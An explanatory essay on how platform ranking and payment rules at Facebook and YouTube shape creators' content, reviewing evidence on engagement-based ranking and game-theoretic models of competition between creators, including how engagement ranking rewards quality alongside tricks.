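Facebook eventually reduced the role of predicted engagement in ranking political posts. In August 2021 it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. It then reduced the visibility of news and politics as a whole. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts from 40 news organizations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to a comparison group of non-news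 pages rose. Low-quality sources lost the most, but reducing the visibility of a whole subject also penalizes publishers that never posted engagement bait. Reactions to news posts rose again after Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended the policy in 2025.

### How much did the 2018 change cause?

The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, which Facebook's researchers and then journalists passed on. No one has published a count of the party's posts before and after the change. If the party had decided to run a nastier campaign, it might well have preferred to blame Facebook.

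Politics was also getting angrier for other reasons. Hagey and Horwitz cite Constella Intelligence, a risk protection firm, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017 and before Facebook changed anything. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that engagement in early 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and that "angry" was the top reaction to political stories. It cautions that the same stories might have risen without help from the algorithm.

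*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) provides more systematic evidence. It examined comments, shares and reactions on the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local political parties in the United States. Reuning and Whitesell gave the share counts in an interview with their university (Kissell, 2022, *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*).

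| Shares of local parties' posts | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 times |
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 times |

Democratic parties posted more often during this period, so the number of posts can't explain the Republican lead. Reuning and colleagues used a changepoint model, which estimates when a series of numbers shifts, and estimated that the shift happened in autumn 2018. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that they found no such jump on Twitter, which counts against the idea that Republicans had simply become more enthusiastic everywhere.

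But the study can't show that the algorithm was responsible, as Reuning himself said, because the researchers couldn't see it. Facebook announced its change in January and planned to introduce it over a few months, but the jump came in the autumn, around the midterm elections. Share counts also don't show whether local parties wrote anything different or just got more exposure.

Meta called the finding "implausible", partly because the 2018 change had reduced public content, including content from political parties. This objection is weak because the change could reduce public content overall while still helping the pages that provoke the most discussion. Mosseri had said when announcing it that its effects would vary from page to page.

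Researchers later compared Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one during the 2020 election. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the ranked feed contained less political content, less from moderate sources and less from sources Facebook considered untrustworthy. The comparison is good evidence about what users saw, but it can't show how ranking had changed the posts themselves, because it was made after some of the fixes and both feeds drew on posts that creators had written for a ranked feed.

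The evidence that creators responded is still fairly strong. A publisher and political parties in several countries described the same response, and the points would have rewarded it. Saying "you use what works" is also an unflattering admission for a party to make. The size of the response is much less certain, and the move from 50% to 80% may not be typical.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

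YouTube's search results and suggestions used to favour videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. *On YouTube's recommendation system* gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and keeps finding fans talking about the match in their bedrooms. YouTube could predict those clicks perfectly and still serve the viewer badly. Clicks were the wrong goal, so on 15 March 2012 the company made watch time the main factor in its recommendations.

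Views immediately fell by 20%. Business Insider reports that just as many people visited the site and that they watched for longer. By May the average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, although some of that rise may have come before the change.

In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, which explains the change, YouTube says it had heard from some creators who made their videos shorter, hoping people would watch a larger proportion of them, and from others who made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups they were probably mistaken, because the system measured how much a video added to a person's whole viewing session.

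Longer videos became popular anyway. The comedian Cody Ko told Digiday that he had lengthened his videos from six or seven minutes to between 12 and 16, with both the algorithm and the extra advertisements in mind. Fine Brothers Entertainment used its data on when viewers stopped watching to move the advertisements in an 11-minute video from the seventh or eighth minute to the fifth or sixth, where more people would sit through them.

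YouTube videos were still getting longer a decade after 2012. Digiday's *Why longer videos are becoming more commonplace on YouTube* cites figures from the video analytics firm Tubular Labs showing that monthly uploads of videos over 20 minutes rose from 1.3 million in July 2022 to 8.5 million in June 2024. The figures don't show that watch-time ranking caused the increase, since more people were also watching YouTube on televisions.

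Todd Beaupré, who runs growth and discovery at YouTube, thinks creators have the causation backwards. In a September 2026 interview covered by PPC Land, he said that people watching on televisions want longer videos and the system recommends what they want. Both explanations may be true, because recommending long videos to meet demand also gives creators a reason to make them. PPC Land adds that YouTube had recently given Shorts, its short vertical videos, more room on the home page and longer videos less, and that outsiders can't tell how much of a trend comes from viewers and how much from YouTube's decisions like this one.

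### From watch time to satisfaction

Watch time is a flawed measure because people can spend a long time on videos they later regret. Beaupré gives the example of a viewer who keeps waiting for a payoff that never comes. To address this, YouTube introduced "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts their time as valued only if they give it four or five.

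Three invented videos, each shown to the same number of people, illustrate the difference. In this example, satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for the same amount of time.

| | Clicks | Minutes per click | Watch time | Rated 4 or 5 stars | Valued watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | **100** | 0.5 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Good five-minute video | 60 | 5 | 300 | 80% | **240** |
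| Same video, padded out | 60 | 8 | **480** | 25% | 120 |

Each measure picks a different winner. Watch time defeats the misleading thumbnail but rewards padding, and the survey catches the padding.

Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict how they would answer. YouTube keeps some of the real answers out of the training data to check the predictions. This deals with the other failure, prediction error, because fresh survey answers could reveal a style of video that the model overrated.

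The check can't show whether a video was good for the person who gave it five stars. YouTube concedes that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore lets the judgements of human evaluators override viewer satisfaction. It trains models on those judgements to score every video, and uses the scores to promote "authoritative" videos and demote "borderline" ones, which come close to breaking its rules.

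After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. An earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Along with Facebook's experience with the angry reaction, this suggests that platforms can remove some bad content with little or no loss of engagement. But these figures only measure what people watched, so they don't show whether creators stopped making such videos.

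Outsiders can't easily judge how far satisfaction has replaced watch time. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube wouldn't tell journalists whether it had abandoned watch time, and the Mozilla Foundation has argued that the platform still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. YouTube's help page now lists "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the system's two goals, along with helping people find videos they want to watch. Beaupré said that clicks, watch time, surveys and likes all count, and that their weights vary between people and over time for the same person. Such a system would be harder for creators to reverse-engineer than Facebook's points, but also harder for outsiders to check.

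### What the platforms pay for in late 2026

Both companies also pay creators, and their payment rules don't exactly match their ranking goals.

Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) reports that Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before. Its main payment programme is by invitation only and covers videos, Stories, photographs and text posts. Earnings depend on "qualified views", which under the March 2026 rules exclude repeat views, views shorter than five seconds and views of videos shorter than ten seconds (Facebook, 2026). Longer watch time and originality can raise the payment. Reactions, comments and shares can also increase earnings by widening a post's distribution, which brings more views.

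These exclusions make it harder to inflate the measure with worthless views. Facebook also tells creators not to write "watch till the end" unless the ending is worth it. But a post that starts a quarrel can easily hold people for more than five seconds. *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026) describes an investigation by ABC News Verify, an Australian fact-checking team, which found that Facebook had monetized accounts described as having white nationalist, neo-Nazi or anti-vaccine links. Some of their posts appeared to break Meta's own payment rules. Meta doesn't publish individual earnings or the weights used to calculate them, so nobody outside the company knows how much those accounts earned.

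Facebook has begun to collect information about what users want that doesn't depend on their clicks. Since October 2026, users have been able to add or remove interests by typing to a chatbot, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). This could help Facebook choose what its recommender should optimize for, though a request for more politics doesn't show whether the user wants explanations or insults. In December, the company moved to limit the reach of unlabelled AI-generated content, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026).

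YouTube shares advertising and subscription revenue with creators who pass an entry threshold. A new channel can currently qualify with 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of qualified watch time in a year or 10 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days. YouTube will double the required hours and views for new applicants on 1 February 2027, according to its announcement *New opportunities to earn and changes to the YouTube Partner Program* (2026). YouTube divides the creators' pool of subscription money according to watch time and views, then pays creators 55% of the amount allocated to long videos and 45% of the amount allocated to Shorts.

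Viewers' star ratings therefore affect a creator's income mainly by changing how often YouTube recommends the creator's videos. Under its published formula for subscription money, YouTube pays the same for a minute of viewing whether the viewer enjoyed or regretted it.

YouTube's payment rules filter out some views that involve little watching. Since August 2026, YouTube's public counter has registered a view from the first frame, but payment still depends on "engaged" views. For Shorts, YouTube's *What are qualified watch hours and Shorts views* (2026) defines these as views that continue past the initial seconds, and excludes loops. A creator who judges a video by the public counter could easily misread what YouTube pays for.

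From February, even channels already in the programme will need 10 million qualified views over the previous 90 days, or about 111,000 a day, to share in Shorts revenue. Channels below that threshold will get no share, so creators near it will have an unusually strong reason to chase a few more views. YouTube plans to offer smaller channels other payments, including extra earnings for starting trends.

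## What do models of competition between creators predict?

Facebook and YouTube found out how creators would respond to new rewards only after introducing them. Researchers can use game-theoretic models to predict the response beforehand, by looking for the Nash equilibrium that a ranking would lead to. In these models, small changes to a ranking can move creators from broadly appealing content into separate niches, and under some rankings creators never stop changing what they make.

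### Users and content as vectors

Many recommenders represent each user and each item by a list of numbers, called a *vector*. Suppose the lists have only two entries, for comedy and music. Someone with the vector (0.9, 0.2) likes comedy much more than music, and a funny song might have the vector (0.6, 0.8). The person's predicted preference for the song is the *inner product* of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.70. In practice, a model learns the vectors from past ratings or clicks. They may have dozens of entries, few of which correspond to a clear category like comedy.

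In Hron and colleagues' *exposure game*, these inner products are the scores in the exposure formula given earlier, and each creator tries to get as much exposure as possible. Every item's vector has length one (its squared entries add up to one), so a creator can't raise everybody's score by making all the entries bigger, and an item with more comedy must have less music.

The formula's temperature, τ, stands for anything that spreads attention beyond the top-scoring item. For example, users may scroll past the first result, or the platform may show lower-scoring items to learn how people react to them, which engineers call *exploration*.

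### Why creators may never settle

Suppose a third of users like only comedy, a third only music and a third only sport. Carla and Dan make one video each, and τ is zero, so each user sees only the video with the higher score. They take turns replacing their videos, each choosing one that wins as many users as possible.

| | Carla's video (comedy, music, sport) | Dan's video (comedy, music, sport) | The mover wins |
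|---|---|---|---|
| Dan moves | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | comedy and sport |
| Carla moves | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | comedy and music |
| Dan moves | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | music and sport |

Dan now has the video that Carla started with, so the cycle can repeat with their roles swapped. Each time, the creator who moves gives up the subject where the rival is strongest and narrowly beats the rival elsewhere.

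Hron and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that an equilibrium in which each creator settles on a single piece of content may not exist. Each creator can win two thirds of the users by responding to whatever the other makes. In an equilibrium both would therefore need at least two thirds, which is impossible because their shares add up to one.

Hron and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium in randomized choices always exists. The three videos in the table work like rock, paper and scissors, since each beats one of the others and loses to the third. If these were the only possible videos, Carla and Dan could each pick one at random, and neither could gain by choosing differently. The full game allows many more videos, and its equilibrium is a more complicated mixture. The probabilities can also describe how a creator who makes many videos divides their time between different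 kinds.

*On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2025) points out that a closely related contest is a version of the *Colonel Blotto game*, which the mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921. Two colonels divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. In the content version, the battlefields are search queries, and each author divides a document of fixed length among them. With three or more battlefields, a colonel who learns his opponent's plan can always beat it by giving up the best-defended battlefield and sending slightly more troops than his opponent to each of the others.

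Authors can settle if the ranking stops rewarding extra emphasis early enough. Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, consider n authors competing over m queries. They let p be the share of a document beyond which writing more about a query no longer improves its score. An equilibrium in single documents exists exactly when

p ≤ 1 / max(⌈2m/n − 1⌉, 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With four authors and ten queries, p can be at most a quarter. If the ranking always rewards more emphasis (p = 1), an equilibrium requires at least as many authors as queries. Even where one exists, authors who keep making their best reply to each other can circle around it without reaching it.

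With endless cycling, topics on a platform would keep going in and out of fashion while users' tastes stayed the same. Creators would drop a subject that people still wanted because a rival had just covered it better, then return to it once the rival had moved on.

A very similar cycle occurred among advertisers who competed for rank with money. Overture, which sold advertising links on search pages, charged advertisers their full bid for each click. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, give the example of a click worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another. The two outbid each other by a cent at a time until the second bids 61 cents. The first then drops to the minimum of 5 cents, the second drops to 6, and the climb starts again. In Overture's records from 2002 and 2003, this sawtooth pattern appeared for most keywords most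 of the time. The advertisers' software could change a bid within minutes. A video takes far longer to make, so a cycle in content would be slower and harder to distinguish from an ordinary change in fashion.

It is unclear how much cycling would hurt users. After every move in the table, two groups see a video that scores 0.8 with them and the third sees one that scores 0.6, for a total of 2.2. The group with the worse video changes each time. If Carla and Dan cooperated, one could make pure comedy and the other an even mix of music and sport, for a total of 2.41, so competition lowers the total by about 9%. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) argues that stability isn't crucial, because its guarantees for users' average welfare hold whether or not creators reach an equilibrium. Nachimovsky and colleagues are more worried because the top documents would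 keep changing for reasons unrelated to editorial judgement. The exposure game also leaves out the effort creators would spend constantly remaking their work.

### Exploration and niches

The less a recommender explores, the more it encourages creators to specialize rather than make content with broad appeal. Suppose half of users like only comedy, half like only music, and ten creators all make an even mix of the two, so each gets 10% of the exposure. If one creator switched to pure comedy, her score would rise from 0.71 to 1 with comedy fans and fall from 0.71 to zero with music fans.

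| Temperature | Exposure if she keeps the mix | Exposure if she switches to comedy |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 10% | 33.8% |
| τ = 1 | 10% | 9.1% |

At the low temperature, a modest lead in score brings her most of the comedy fans' attention, and if she loses the music fans, she loses only the 5% of total exposure that came from them. At the high temperature, exposure rises almost in proportion to the score, so she does best by maximizing her average score over all users, which means making content for the average user. Hron and colleagues prove a general version of this result: at a high enough temperature, if everyone makes content for the average user, nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by doing anything else.

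Exploration does give unusual content more chances to appear, but in a feed that distributes attention almost at random, most of those chances are with people who don't want it. The incentive is also weak. In the example, a creator who preferred comedy would lose less than a tenth of her exposure by making it. The result may not apply to a platform that gives extra exposure only to new or obscure creators, because a temperature spreads attention across everything.

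Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, find the same pattern when creators are rewarded for engagement rather than exposure, so a view counts for more when the user likes the item more. Simulated creators repeatedly made their best reply to each other, using user vectors from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The creators settled in all 360 runs at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, in 342 at a temperature of 0.01, and in 269 when the feed showed each user only the top item. They specialized more at lower temperatures. A platform might therefore have to accept some instability in return for variety, although a run that fails to settle doesn't prove that no equilibrium exists.

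Some evidence suggests that precise recommendations increase the reward for less mainstream work. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations moved viewing from a few hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles. The most obscure titles remained hard to recommend well because few people had watched them. The experiment measured what people watched, so it can't show whether studios then made more films for narrower audiences.

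### Auditing a ranking before launch

Hron and colleagues used MovieLens and the music-listening dataset LastFM to test their proposal for inspecting a ranking before launch. They trained standard recommenders on each dataset, kept the learned user vectors, and added 10 or 100 simulated creators. They then repeatedly adjusted each creator's vector in small steps to increase that creator's exposure, until the vectors stopped changing.

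At a temperature of 1, the creators in the audit converged on the same content in both datasets. At lower temperatures they made different content, except for a few small clusters. On MovieLens, where 71% of users were men, increasing the number of entries in each vector from 3 to 50 pushed creators further towards content that the model predicted men would like. On LastFM, the longer vectors favoured content typical of male artists. Engineers normally choose the length of the vectors to improve predictions, and might not think to check how it affects what creators make.

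The audit's predictions are untested because Hron and colleagues had no access to a platform where they could compare them with what creators later did, and they warn against treating the results as definitive. The program also searches only for points where small changes no longer help, so it could miss a creator's reason to switch to something completely different. Its output is a list of numbers, which people can't judge as they could judge actual content. *CSP* (2025) describes a simulator that could help with this last problem, because its players write documents that an auditor could read. They rewrite these documents round by round, seeing the new ranking and their rivals' text each time.

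### When quality costs money

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, let creators choose how much to spend on quality. An item's vector p can now have any length. Its direction is the item's *genre*, and its length, written ‖p‖, is its quality. Each user sees only the item with the highest inner product, and the creator's profit is

profit = number of users won − ‖p‖^β

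where β, which is at least 1, controls how steeply costs rise.

This model has no equilibrium in which each creator always produces the same item. A creator who is tied with a rival can win outright by adding a tiny bit of quality, while a creator who is ahead can cut quality slightly and still win at a lower cost. So creators randomize. With one user and two creators, each randomizes quality so that an item of quality q wins with probability q^β. The item also costs q^β to produce, so every quality between 0 and 1 earns zero profit on average.

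Suppose there are two users, one who likes only comedy and one who likes only music. An item worth x to the comedy fan alone costs x^β. To be worth x to both fans, it needs a length of √2·x, which costs 2^(β/2) times as much. That is 1.4 times as much if β is 1, twice as much if β is 2, and four times as much if β is 4. The audience only doubles, so we should expect creators to stop making content for both once β passes 2.

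To check this, suppose both creators make an even mix of comedy and music and vary only its quality. An item that beats its rival wins both users, so for creators to break even, an item of quality q has to win with probability q^β/2. If one of them switches to pure comedy of quality q, it is worth q to the comedy fan, while a mixed item of quality r is worth only r/√2. The specialist therefore wins the comedy fan whenever r is below √2·q, which happens with probability (√2·q)^β/2 (as long as this is no more than 1). Subtracting the cost gives

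specialist's profit = q^β × (2^(β/2 − 1) − 1)

This is negative when β is below 2, zero at 2 and positive above it. At β = 4, for example, the specialist can be certain of winning the comedy fan with a quality of about 0.84, which costs her 0.5. She makes a profit of 0.5, while her rival makes none. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no other blend does better when β is at most 2, so the shared genre persists up to exactly that value.

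When β is above 2, they find an equilibrium in which both creators make items of the same quality but choose at random from every possible blend of comedy and music, with even blends the most likely. Of any two such items, one leans more towards comedy and wins the comedy fan, and the other wins the music fan. Each creator therefore always earns 1, pays 2/β to make the item, and makes a profit of 1 − 2/β.

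Competition doesn't remove this profit, because a slightly better item often wins no new users. When creators share a genre, a slight improvement on the rival's item wins both users, so creators keep raising quality until no profit is left. When the rival's item is in a different genre, winning the rival's user takes a much larger improvement. With more creators, the profit per creator shrinks towards zero. Different genres give users content closer to their tastes, but creators have less reason to make it good, and Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open how users fare overall.

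Specialization depends on how much users differ. If the angle between two equally large groups' vectors is θ, creators can all share one genre as long as β is at most 2/(1 − cos θ). This limit is 2 when the groups' tastes have nothing in common (θ = 90°) and 4 when θ = 60°. When Jagadeesan and colleagues estimated the limit on MovieLens, it generally fell as they added entries to the vectors, because vectors with more entries capture more differences between users. So the number of entries, which changed whom creators catered to in Hron and colleagues' audit, probably also affects how varied their content is.

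### How realistic are these creators?

The creators in these games know exactly how the ranking works. Nachimovsky and colleagues ran competitions among 84 students who didn't have this knowledge. The students wrote short documents and tried to get them ranked highly for three related queries. After each of the ten rounds, they saw the other documents and where each had ranked. Their documents gradually became more like those of previous winners.

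*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that researchers have seen this "mimicking the winner" among human authors, among AI agents, and when the two compete against each other. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found that real web pages changed in similar ways over time, though nobody knows whether their authors were trying to rank for the queries studied.

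Carla and Dan, by contrast, each abandon the subject where their rival is strongest. That works only because they know what the ranking rewards. Someone who can't tell why a document won is safer copying it. Models that assume creators have full information may therefore overestimate how readily creators spread out. But the students' three queries were all about one topic, which left little room for niches, and the YouTubers Kerkhof studied did move into niches when advertising became more lucrative.

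A search engine can discourage copying by favouring documents that differ from those ranked above them. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) analyse two common ways of doing this and show that authors may have no equilibrium under either. The researchers also assume full information, but deliberately, to separate the effects of the ranking from those of authors' mistaken guesses about it.

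Hron and colleagues' assumption of full control is even less realistic. A creator can add jokes to a video without knowing how this will change its vector. The student competitions suggest that an author's control also depends on the ranking model. About two thirds of the winning documents ranked first for all three queries when the model used hand-picked features such as word counts, compared with fewer than 9% when it was a neural network. These models of competition also assume that all creators have the same abilities and costs, but real creators differ in what they can make well. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect differences in cost to lead to more specialization.

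Users' tastes never change in these models. Acharya and colleagues mention separate research in which recommendations do shift users' preferences. If people came to like what they saw most often, a feed that pushed creators towards the average user might also make users more alike, which would shrink the audience for niche content. Hron and colleagues also fix the total amount of attention, so dissatisfied users cannot leave.

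### Why these models can't show gaming

In these models, a higher score always means a better match for the user. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the inner product the "inferred user value", and extra quality never lowers it for any user. Acharya and colleagues use the same formula for users' total benefit and creators' total engagement. Their finding that users do best at low temperatures therefore comes from the same calculation as their finding about creators, and is not independent evidence that users are better off.

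These models use a single formula for engagement and value to the user, unlike the earlier example with quality and bait, which had a separate formula for each. A creator can gain exposure by matching users' tastes more closely or, in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, by improving quality, but no choice raises the score while making the content worse for the user. The models can therefore show how a ranking affects variety and stability, but not how creators game it.

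## When does ranking by engagement reward tricks along with quality?

Immorlica and colleagues model competing creators using separate formulas for engagement and for value to the user, so the model can include tricks that raise engagement without benefiting the user. Ranking by engagement rewards quality in this model, but creators improve quality mainly so that users will tolerate more tricks.

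### The model

Two or more creators each make one post, choosing how much quality, q, and how many tricks, b, to put into it. In the simplest version, every formula is a straight line:

- engagement = q + b
- value to the user = q − b/t + α
- cost to the creator = q + γb

The paper's example is retweets on Twitter. A creator can earn them by checking facts carefully or, with much less effort, by changing a few words to make a tweet more offensive.

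The user's tolerance for tricks is t. If t is 2, a unit of tricks takes away half a unit of value. A post that took no effort, such as a blurry photo of a friend's dog, has value α. A unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort and a unit of tricks takes γ, which is at least 0 but below 1, so tricks are always the easier way to raise engagement.

The platform shows each user the highest-engagement post whose value to that user isn't negative. If every post has negative value to a user, that user leaves and gets zero. A creator earns 1 when a user sees her post, and she bears the cost of making it whether or not anyone sees it.

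### Two creators and identical users

Suppose there are two creators and all users have t = 1, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. A creator who wants a certain amount of engagement will get as much of it as she can from tricks. A post with no quality is worth 0.5 to users, so it can carry 0.5 units of tricks before they refuse it. After that, each extra unit of tricks needs an extra unit of quality to make up for it. Every post that creators make in equilibrium therefore satisfies

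q = max(0, b/t − α)

Creators have to randomize, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model. With two creators, a post's chance of winning equals its cost. For example, a post with 1 unit of tricks and 0.5 of quality costs 0.6 and wins 60% of the time. The most expensive post worth making costs 1 and contains 1.36 units of tricks and 0.86 of quality. With P creators, a post that costs C beats any one rival with probability C^(1/(P−1)), so its chance of beating all P−1 rivals is again C.

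The averages below are for the post that the user ends up seeing.

| Ranking | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.62 | 0.0004 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Ranking by engagement produces plenty of quality, but users get almost no benefit from it because creators add tricks that offset the quality. When the platform ranks by quality, creators compete on quality alone. When it picks posts at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so creators make none.

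When a platform ranks posts by engagement, if one post made in equilibrium has more tricks than another, it also has at least as much quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for identical users whenever tricks take effort, and the proof also covers nonlinear formulas. So we should expect lurid headlines on well-researched articles, since the research gives readers a reason to tolerate the headline.

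The table also shows that users do better with random recommendations than with engagement ranking. For identical users, this is true whenever α is above zero. If α is zero or negative, users get no benefit from either method. In a version of the model about watch time, with two kinds of user, either method can be better for users. Engagement ranking did better in cases where the two groups had similar tolerance, and random recommendations did better in cases where their tolerance differed widely.

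The comparison between engagement ranking and random feeds depends heavily on what effortless posts are worth. A blurry dog photo from a friend may be worth something, but most effortless posts from strangers probably aren't. The model also assumes a fixed number of creators, but a real platform that picked posts at random would attract enormous amounts of spam. The result is therefore a stronger argument against engagement ranking than it is for random feeds.

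### Making tricks more expensive

In the two-creator example, making tricks harder to pull off lowers the average quality that users see, even though a platform might do this to improve its content.

| Cost of tricks (γ) | Quality | Tricks | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Being seen is worth 1, so no creator will put more than 1 unit of effort into a post. Creators keep using tricks because they still produce engagement with less effort than quality does, but effort spent on tricks leaves less for quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical and α is above −1, quality falls steadily as γ rises, for any number of creators. Quality is as high as it would be under ranking by quality only if tricks take no effort.

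They conclude that publishing a ranking algorithm may improve quality, because creators who know the formula don't have to spend effort working out how to game it. This is a weak reason to publish if the aim is to help users. In the table, users gain slightly as tricks take more effort, even though quality falls, because creators use fewer tricks.

The result also depends on γ staying below 1. Above 1, improving quality takes less effort than using tricks to raise engagement, so creators drop tricks entirely and the average quality in the example jumps back to 0.67. A platform should make tricks hard enough to push γ above 1 if it can, since making them only moderately harder reduces both tricks and quality.

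### How chasing engagement can reduce it

For a fixed set of posts, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as any other ranking. Once creators adapt to how posts are ranked, ranking by quality can sometimes produce more, but only if users differ. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if users are identical, ranking by engagement always produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

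Suppose half of users are strict (t = 0.1) and half are tolerant (t = 0.7), tricks take no effort, and α is 1. A post made without effort can carry 0.1 units of tricks before strict users refuse it and 0.7 before tolerant users do. A creator can't use enough tricks to win the tolerant users without losing the strict ones. In equilibrium, each of two creators in effect tosses a coin to decide which group to aim at.

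| Post aimed at | Quality | Tricks | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict users | 0 to 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.65 |
| Tolerant users | 0 to 0.25 | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.70 to 1.13 |

A quarter of the time, both creators aim at tolerant users, and strict users find nothing they will accept. Creators also invest less because each is mostly competing for half the audience. Average engagement is 0.56. If the platform ranks by quality, the better post wins the whole audience, so creators invest up to 1 unit of quality and engagement averages 0.67.

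This result is easy to reverse. If the tolerant group's t rises from 0.7 to 1, the engagement ranking wins by 0.69 to 0.67, because those users accept many more tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove only that quality ranking wins in some cases. Those cases have two creators, free tricks and a large number of user types whose tolerances follow a particular pattern, though their numerical estimates suggest that two types are enough.

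The example also shows that the model predicts quality and tricks will rise together only among posts aimed at the same group of users. Posts aimed at tolerant users have far more tricks and less quality than posts aimed at the other group, so the correlation between quality and tricks across all posts is about −0.4.

### Angry tweets and likes

Immorlica and colleagues predicted that quality and tricks rise together. They tested this on tweets that Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter users had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4. Immorlica and colleagues treated anger as the trick and the number of likes as a measure of quality.

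| Correlation between anger and likes | All tweets | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-ranked feed | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological feed | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All six correlations are positive but weak, and only the last is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be weak partly because people use the anger scale differently.

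Likes are a questionable measure of quality because they are a form of engagement, which tricks also increase in the model. If angry tweets attract more likes, anger and likes would be correlated even if the tweets' authors had put no extra effort into quality. Many other emotions, including positive ones, were also correlated with likes, so people may just like emotional tweets. A famous author's tweets could also get more likes because more people see them. The data fit these simpler explanations as well as they fit the model.

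Staff at several platforms report what looks like the opposite pattern. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarize a workshop where many participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to get low quality scores. This may still be consistent with the model, because platforms' quality scores often penalize clickbait, spam or toxicity. A low score may therefore mean that a post has many tricks, not that its author put little work into it. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the correlation among posts people were shown can differ from the correlation among all posts, because the ranking has already selected for both engagement and quality. The same problem affects the tweets from Twitter's ranked feed.

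An experiment that changes creators' rewards is better evidence than any of these correlations. In Serra-Garcia's experiment, freelance writers included less information when she paid them for attention. This fits the model's prediction that quality is lower under an engagement ranking than under a quality ranking, but the experiment doesn't test whether posts with more tricks also tend to be higher in quality.

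### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues had collected the tweets to find out whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

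Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and the difference among political tweets was 0.75. The ranked feed was also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and its political tweets left people feeling worse about their opponents.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, participants slightly preferred the ranked feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18. This supports the idea that ranking by engagement selects posts people don't value, though mainly among political tweets. It doesn't support the more extreme prediction that, when users are identical, the ranked feed is worth almost nothing to them.

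Milli and colleagues then rebuilt each person's feed from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but largely because they left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more material might be able to avoid leaving out the other side.

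Like the 2020 comparison of Facebook's ranked and chronological feeds, the audit can't test how creators respond. If the ranking had made everyone's posts angrier, the chronological feed would contain angrier posts too, and the comparison would understate the effect. The audit's participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

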